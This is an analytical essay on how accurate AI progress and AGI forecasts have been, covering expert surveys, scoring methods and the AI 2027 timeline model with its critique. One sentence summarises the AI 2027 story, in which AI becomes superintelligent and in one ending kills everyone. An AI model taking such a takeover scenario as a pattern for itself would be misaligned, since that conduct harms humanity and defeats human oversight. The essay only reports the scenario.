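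Experts' forecasts of what AI systems could do have mostly been too low. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

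A reader of that report thought the miss looked worse than it was. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but they had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's score was only two higher than their combined total. This is a fair objection to such a small test, but the forecast was still wrong, because the panel had been asked to predict the best score by a single model and had expected the rise to take five years.

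The pattern continued in the spring of 2026. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

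The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the same survey's forecasts for AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

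The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it isn't the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, which puts the even-odds date some years after 2050. This estimate is rough, because the product of two medians need not match any real person's view, but it's closer to what the panel said.

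Forecasts on questions that resolve by vote can also be misread. The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out in November 2025.

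LEAP can also show whether people learn from their misses, because its panellists answer some questions twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity ranks at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Experts now give a 35% chance to levels 9 and 10 together, which is close to the definition of transformative AI, and superforecasters give 31.5%. The superforecasters, who had expected slower AI progress than the experts in 2022, moved further, as they should have if they were learning. But both groups were also exposed to the same news and changing opinions, which could also explain the rise.

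### 2,778 researchers and two different dates

Surveys of AI researchers cover more people than LEAP, but in less depth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, with about 250 answers per task. They gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, including building a payment processing site from scratch, fine-tuning a language model unaided and folding laundry.

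The forecasters' biggest known errors were about mathematics. They predicted that proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem would be among the few tasks to take AI more than a decade. By October 2026, AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems, and OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

Most of the other milestones are hard to score because of how the survey defined "feasible". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The question resolves as true once a lab does the task, but it can hardly ever resolve as false, because a lab might be able to do a task that nobody has done yet. If no lab has bothered with a dull task, we may never learn that forecasts about it were too optimistic.

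The survey's best-known results are its dates for full human-level AI. The researchers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates were 69 years apart even though, as in the 2016 survey, the two questions should have had much the same answer.

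Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. The questions differed in other ways that may have mattered. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had respondents think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job may have made full automation seem more remote.

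A subtler change in how the question was asked also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give machines a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of doing every task, and the others gave a probability for each of several fixed years. The forecasts put a 50% chance 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

If machines can do every task in 2050, AI researchers' forecasts from a single survey could be scored as off by three years or by 66, depending on which wording of the question is used. Scores of such forecasts therefore partly measure the wording. A fair scorer would have to choose the wording before knowing the answer, or score every version.

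Levermore (2023) scored forecasts for narrow tasks from the 2016 survey, an earlier one in the series whose forecasts have had longer to resolve. The experts' median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones to be met by then, and ten had been. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if all the dates had been 1.5 times further away and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer, so the group's forecasts were not clearly too early or too late. He counted a milestone as met only if someone had publicly reached it.

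Researchers then revised their forecasts in the wrong direction, predicting later dates shortly before progress sped up. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and the later surveys, 15 had later predicted dates by 2023. Some delay is natural, because people who had expected a task to be achieved by 2020 had seen that date pass.

### Who was too slow, and by how much

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026, he checked who had been right. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been too optimistic, though in his view only slightly.

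Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which earns a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

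Measuring the researchers' error as 28 years slightly exaggerates it, because a median of 2054 leaves room for an earlier date. The fair test is how much probability they gave to a date this early. If they thought each year equally likely to bring the breakthrough, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. That is still a bad miss, but it is more like the superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad than an error of three decades.

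The deadline in a question also affects how bad a miss looks. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter at most 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although the event came 14 years before the deadline and most of the panel surely expected it later.

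Other errors were smaller. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel forecast. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But Todd and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

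He attributes his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if steady progress added the same number of points each time. At low scores, progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% would also take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%. People who make this second mistake will keep being surprised, because scores seem to rise slowly and then jump.

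A group with much shorter timelines than the LEAP panel predicted benchmark results more accurately. The group was 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, who answered a survey around the start of 2025 about AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
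|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
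| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These volunteers forecast the FrontierMath score almost exactly, while most of the LEAP panel, answering months later with more evidence, predicted a lower score for a date a year later. Half of the volunteers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, which made them the sort of people critics suspect of exaggeration, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. They overestimated public concern, perhaps because they think about AI often and assume that others do too.

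They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for computer security, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Some forecasters had worried that the company would be reluctant to report a higher risk, so they were predicting OpenAI's decisions as much as its technology.

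The recent record therefore contradicts the idea that AI forecasts are mostly hype, but forecasts haven't always erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023), reviewing AI questions on Metaculus, cites a July 2021 study of 64 resolved questions that found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress slightly faster than it came. Anyone who had corrected for that bias by moving their dates later would have done even worse over the next five years. Someone who makes every forecast earlier after reading Todd is taking the same risk.

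### What a year without AGI shows

Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the first gave the actual outcome 80% and the second gave it 98%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.98 / 0.80). Someone who had trusted them equally should then trust the second slightly more, by about 55 to 45. If AGI does arrive, the evidence favours the first by a factor of ten.

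Even if both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take 12 years without AGI before the record favoured the second by more than ten to one. They would probably have changed their minds long before then. In a real example from the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he doesn't, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

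So "they said AGI was coming and it didn't" is a poor argument against people who gave it a 20% chance, but a much better one against people who were nearly certain. If a year passes without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance that year had put only 5% on what happened. The forecaster who gave it 2% had put 98% on what happened, almost 20 times as much.

Forecasts about AGI can't be checked for years, and so far the people who were right about smaller questions disagree about the larger ones, so their record doesn't show whose forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Among the 421 volunteers, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected them later. But 90% of the volunteers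 expected such machines by 2040, so this comparison covers a narrow range of views.

Epoch AI's explanation is that people with different AGI timelines can make similar benchmark forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how much progress towards human-level AI a rising benchmark score indicates. A forecaster can therefore predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive. Measures of AI's real-world effects might better distinguish forecasters with different timelines, but the volunteers predicted revenue and public concern less accurately than most of the benchmarks.

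### From 300 days to 30 years

Superforecasters built their record on questions about the near future. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But forecasting 2050 means predicting almost 30 times as far ahead as 300 days.

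In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser collected past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Many predictions were too vague to check. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities or had much incentive to be accurate, and there was usually no simple baseline to show whether the questions had been easy. He found that hardly anyone had kept the records needed to tell whether people can forecast decades ahead, but his conclusion is often quoted as showing that nobody can.

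In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts he had kept from 1988 and 1997. Experts had estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and whose borders would change, over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than experts in other fields on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

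This is the best available evidence that people can have some skill at long-range forecasting, but the questions were chosen to give forecasters a chance of doing well. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, so a forecaster can do well by expecting most countries to stay as they are, whereas a forecast of transformative AI predicts a change. The nuclear result is somewhat more encouraging than the one about borders, because weapons programmes take years and leave signs that specialists can detect, and AI development similarly depends on chips, data centres and money. But a specialist in nuclear weapons in 1988 could study several countries that had already built them, while no one has yet seen a society build AGI.

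Skill can fail to carry over even between short questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse when the institute tried them on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. People who study these systems don't yet know how far the systems' skill extends. Human forecasters may not share this weakness, but the result is a reason to test for it before assuming that a good record on elections applies to AGI.

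### Whose record counts

Company leaders did reasonably well in Todd's comparison but badly on a website that grades famous predictions. In September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true. The misses included predictions from Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code, and from Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

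The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger marks a forecast as missed when its date passes, while Todd asks how late it was. He suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That makes their forecasts more useful than a score of one in five implies, but they could still be off by a factor of three, which matters far more over ten years than over six months.

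The Ledger also says that it tracks the loudest predictions. People repeat predictions because they're startling, and startling predictions fail more often than dull ones. A list of them can show that famous claims deserve suspicion, but it can't show how accurate AI forecasters are in general.

The Ledger's grading rules can also be disputed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists kept rising. That number is a good test of his advice, but he predicted that deep learning would read scans better, and hospitals could keep employing radiologists even if it did.

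For the single success, the Ledger credits Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, based on a bet with Paul Christiano. In their exchange, Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky did better, but at 16% his Brier score would be 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, where lower is better, and either would have scored 0.25 by saying 50%. A scoreboard with only hits and misses counts Yudkowsky's forecast as a success even though he thought the event would probably not happen.

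Todd's comparison also has a selection problem. He published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts he discussed were for the end of the year. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes the forecast level, but it can't be shown to be too high until December 31. The same applies to questions with deadlines in 2030 or 2040, which can resolve years early only if the event happens. Any comparison made before the deadlines will therefore overrepresent forecasts that underestimated progress. This can't explain the largest misses, such as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make the general pattern look more one-sided than it will once all the forecasts have resolved.

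Forecasters who grade themselves have even more room to be generous. Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated range and admits that the other two were far too slow. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewing their predictions for the year asked two AI models whether each had come true. Outside judges help, but they still have to apply the forecaster's wording.

People can dispute the result of a forecasting contest even when its rules are fixed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. A linear trend through earlier results had pointed to late 2026, whereas in February the LEAP panel's groups had given dates from 2028 to 2033 for AI to win, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters'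 predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing the latest AI systems with people who had last taken part in 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection is sound, because the institute adjusts statistically for the different questions, and this adjustment becomes less reliable as the human results get older.

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting the arrival of AGI, because there is no past result to check forecasts against. People who claim a good track record are therefore relying on forecasts about other kinds of questions. Tetlock's forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons are further from AGI in subject than forecasts about a programming benchmark, but his cover decades and the benchmark forecasts cover months. Anyone who relies on a track record has to decide whether subject or time span matters more, and they can't determine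 that from a Brier score.

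## Judging a forecast before its outcome is known

People who have to plan around AGI can't wait to see whose forecast was right, but they can check whether a forecaster defined the event, whether the probabilities are consistent, and which assumptions produced the date. Such checks find mistakes, though a careless forecaster can still be right by luck. Passing the checks doesn't make a date correct either. Cotra set out her method carefully but badly underestimated progress in algorithms.

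### What has to happen

Three forecasts from 2026 seem to disagree about AGI by more than 20 years, but each has a different target.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, an annual review of the field | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, April | "Automated coder": a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
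| LEAP experts, spring | AGI: a commercial system outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050 (median, if it happens by 2100) |

Nobody could show that the first forecast was wrong. At the end of 2027, its defenders could cite AI's mathematical proofs, its critics could cite an office job that AI still did badly, and no rule would settle the argument. The other two forecasts could both be right, because AI might take over programming in 2028 and still be worse than good lawyers for another 20 years. Also, a system that a company kept for its own use could count as an automated coder but would not meet LEAP's definition.

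An exact definition can still be hard to apply. Whether an AI counts as an automated coder depends on what a company would choose if it had to give up either its engineers or its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. LEAP's panel votes on whether a definition has been met.

Forecasters also need to state their assumptions about the rest of the world. For more than a year, the AI Futures Project didn't make clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed that they didn't. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) resolved this by forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A ban on AI research would therefore not prove these forecasts wrong, but someone using them to choose a career would also want to know how likely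 a ban is.

Some disagreements remain after the definitions are clear. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That capability is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI, but the LEAP panel's answers in the spring gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Lifland's group had newer evidence and assumed no deliberate slowdown, but the two groups also clearly expect different things from AI.

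### A distribution, a date and a log

In early 2026 Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. When a forecaster thinks such AI could come soon but might take decades, the year they consider most likely will usually be well before their median.

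In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that AI Futures Project had delayed its timeline by about three years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the article among several that mistakenly compared the group's old most likely year with the output of a new model. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. Three years was still about right, since between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI became later by roughly two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

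Those figures come from a dated log, which makes it harder for forecasters to remember only their good guesses. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022, and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035.

A log can also make a forecaster's history look tidier than it was. The entry for 2018 is a guess based on one answer Kokotajlo gave on Metaculus, and the entry for late 2020 is about a "point of no return", not AGI. The group's coding milestone also changed, from a "superhuman coder" in April 2025 to the somewhat weaker automated coder in December. Anyone who compares forecasts from before and after a change like this may think the forecasters changed their minds when they were actually forecasting a different event.

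A forecast can be vague even if it gives a full probability distribution. If the range runs from next year to the second half of the century, hardly any outcome will count against it. Such a wide range may honestly describe what the forecaster knows, but AGI arriving somewhere inside it wouldn't be enough to make the forecast a success.

### Coherence and sensitivity

The probability of AGI by 2030 can't exceed the probability by 2040, because any future with AGI by 2030 also has it by 2040. Similarly, a milestone can't be more likely by a given date than one that has to come before it.

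Conditional forecasts allow a stronger check. Suppose a forecaster gives an automated coder a 50% chance by 2030. They give AGI by 2035 an 80% chance if the coder arrives by then and 10% if it doesn't. Their overall probability of AGI by 2035 must be

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

If they say 25%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though the check can't show which. The large survey of AI authors failed a simpler check, giving dates of 2047 and 2116 for what should have been nearly the same event.

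Coherent numbers can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by each date from 2030 to 2100 passes every coherence check. Coherent forecasts can also look inconsistent, because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians of its parts. If a project has six stages, each with a median length of four months but some chance of a very long delay, the median for the whole project will be more than 24 months.

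Sensitivity tests show which assumptions matter most. The simplest method in the August 2026 update uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time gives very different dates.

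| Assumption | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of only 1.04 today | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, and Kokotajlo considered an uplift of 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers today would therefore improve the forecast more than a long debate about whether the endpoint should be 20 or 32.

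A sensitivity test can't reveal a problem with an assumption that nobody thought to vary, such as the steady doubling itself. Forecasters often try to compensate by using several methods. Kokotajlo found that extrapolating uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they would give, which makes the agreement better evidence. But he chose the inputs to all three methods and fed them into the same larger model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had forecast independently. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift method before he set his own inputs.

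### Early indicators

A forecaster can also name in advance something that should happen within a year or so if the forecast is on track. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that AI would advance very fast in 2025. If it had, then by August it might have been able to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with a 50% success rate. AI had not reached that level. The length of task it could complete was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days, but there had been no very large jump, and Greenblatt revised his forecast.

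Forecasters can commit themselves further by publishing, before a test, what they will believe after each possible result. Otherwise, they could treat a pass as confirmation and a failure as irrelevant. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2032 and thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will pass some difficult test next year. If passing would raise their forecast to 60%, failing must lower it to 10%, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

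An indicator is useful only if people who disagree about AGI also disagree about the indicator. If one forecaster gives a benchmark result a 70% chance and another gives it 60%, the result will be only weak evidence for either forecaster's view of AGI. The one-year survey that Epoch AI analysed was partly meant to track an "AI 2027 worldview", but most of its questions were about benchmarks, which people with early and late timelines predicted about equally well.

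The speed of AI research is a better indicator, because the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive from the AI Futures Project's model, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast. In November, the group concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that this had happened. Its forecasters then all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

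The group got a new date by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November. The median arrival date of the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

A model that assigned the observed result such a low probability may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may match only because their settings are extreme. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the increase was a guess.

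### Paying people to agree, and getting them to argue

When a question won't resolve for decades, organisers can pay forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed this method, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each person's reward depends on how close they come to the other group's median. Because the groups can't communicate, the obvious way to predict the other group's median is to work out the right answer. On questions that did resolve, Karger and colleagues found that the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by paying for accuracy directly. The 2022 tournament on existential risk used it for questions about distant dates.

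Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a question they would otherwise answer carelessly. But it can't detect an error that both groups share, and it can penalize someone who avoids the error. The superforecasters' median forecast gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did win gold, so 50% would have been a much better forecast. Yet under a squared penalty for missing the superforecasters' median, someone who said 50% would have lost 0.23, while someone who copied the median would have lost nothing.

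The method is especially risky for a stigmatised topic. Suppose everyone in both groups privately gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030, but expects the others to give a more respectable 10%. Each person then earns the most by saying 10%, and the two groups' agreement looks like independent confirmation. The forecast would be a result of pluralistic ignorance, reinforced by the payments. Organisers could check for this by also asking people anonymously what they believe.

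Structured debate makes people explain their disagreements. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to debate for several weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included a wider range of disasters, the medians were much closer, at about 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, though the debate didn't show which group was right.

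Opponents can also find errors that friendly reviewers miss, but only if they are willing to do tedious work. The reviewers of *AI 2027* mostly read the story, and few appear to have looked closely at the timeline calculation published with it.

### How the AI 2027 model worked

The AI Futures Project published the story *AI 2027* in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in the middle of that year, is superintelligent by early 2028, and kills everyone in one of the two endings.

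The story came with five research supplements. One of them forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods projected METR's measurements forward. In early 2025, AI could complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes with an 80% success rate, and the forecasters estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, and Lifland chose ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real jobs. The model added some time for making the AI cheap and fast, and subtracted some because AI would speed up the research. It drew the inputs at random many times to produce a probability for each date.

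The shape of the curve mattered a great deal. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

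After t months, the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6). It reaches about 24 hours after 22.5 months and more than 200 years of work after 40 months, and it becomes infinite after 45 months. Without any speed-up from AI doing research, the two curves reach the forecasters' thresholds at very different times.

| Horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
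| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research. They then added estimates of how long AI would take to handle everything that makes real work harder than the test, such as very large programs.

### What titotal found

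In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the calculation and its code. In it, titotal (2025) wrote that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or match existing data well before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one did neither.

Criticism focused mainly on the superexponential curve. The curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, so an AI with a horizon of a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder almost as soon as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. One reader reduced the starting horizon in the simulation to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date was still 2035. The model also used the same 10% reduction in every simulation, even though this was one of the inputs that affected the date most. A basic sensitivity test would have revealed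 both problems.

METR had only 11 data points, too few to determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, and showed when each would reach the two thresholds.

| Assumption about time horizons | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
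|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration since 2019 continues | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025, which is called a backcast. It implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The central superexponential curve also missed METR's earlier measurements.

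The forecasters presented two pieces of work that weren't part of the calculation. They showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. They also shared a graph of accelerating time horizons that the model hadn't produced. The graph left out the two earliest data points, and its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Readers who checked new AI systems against the graph were therefore not testing the forecast.

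titotal made a mistake as well, accusing the forecasters of leaving an input out of their write-up, then finding it there and apologising.

### The reply

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and the AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in the model. The organization answered in full in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Correcting the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

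One programming error in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI research accounted for nine months of the change and also caused much of the poor backcast. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fitted past data much better and the exponential curve fitted worse. The group admitted that this was luck, because it hadn't run a backcast before publishing.

A 27-month shift is large for a forecast published with a story with a year in its title. But 2027 only had to be a plausible date for the story, and a 30% chance makes it plausible.

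The group kept the accelerating curve. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve can't reach in a finite time. It also argued that someone who can plan a 1,000-year project needs few new skills to plan a 2,000-year one, while a two-minute task may require knowledge that a one-minute task doesn't.

If such an AI is possible, the argument about infinity shows that growth must accelerate at some point, but not that it will do so before a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland intuitively expected acceleration to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He tested the 10% figure by judging how much harder various jumps in task length were, without knowing what his answers implied for the model. This blinding was good practice, though his answers were still intuitions. They implied that each doubling would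 take about 7% less effort at short horizons and 30% less at long ones.

The group replied to the nanosecond example that such a weak AI would also be improving more slowly, so it made no sense to change the starting horizon and keep the same doubling time. That is reasonable, but the original model treated the two as separate inputs and included no warning to change them together.

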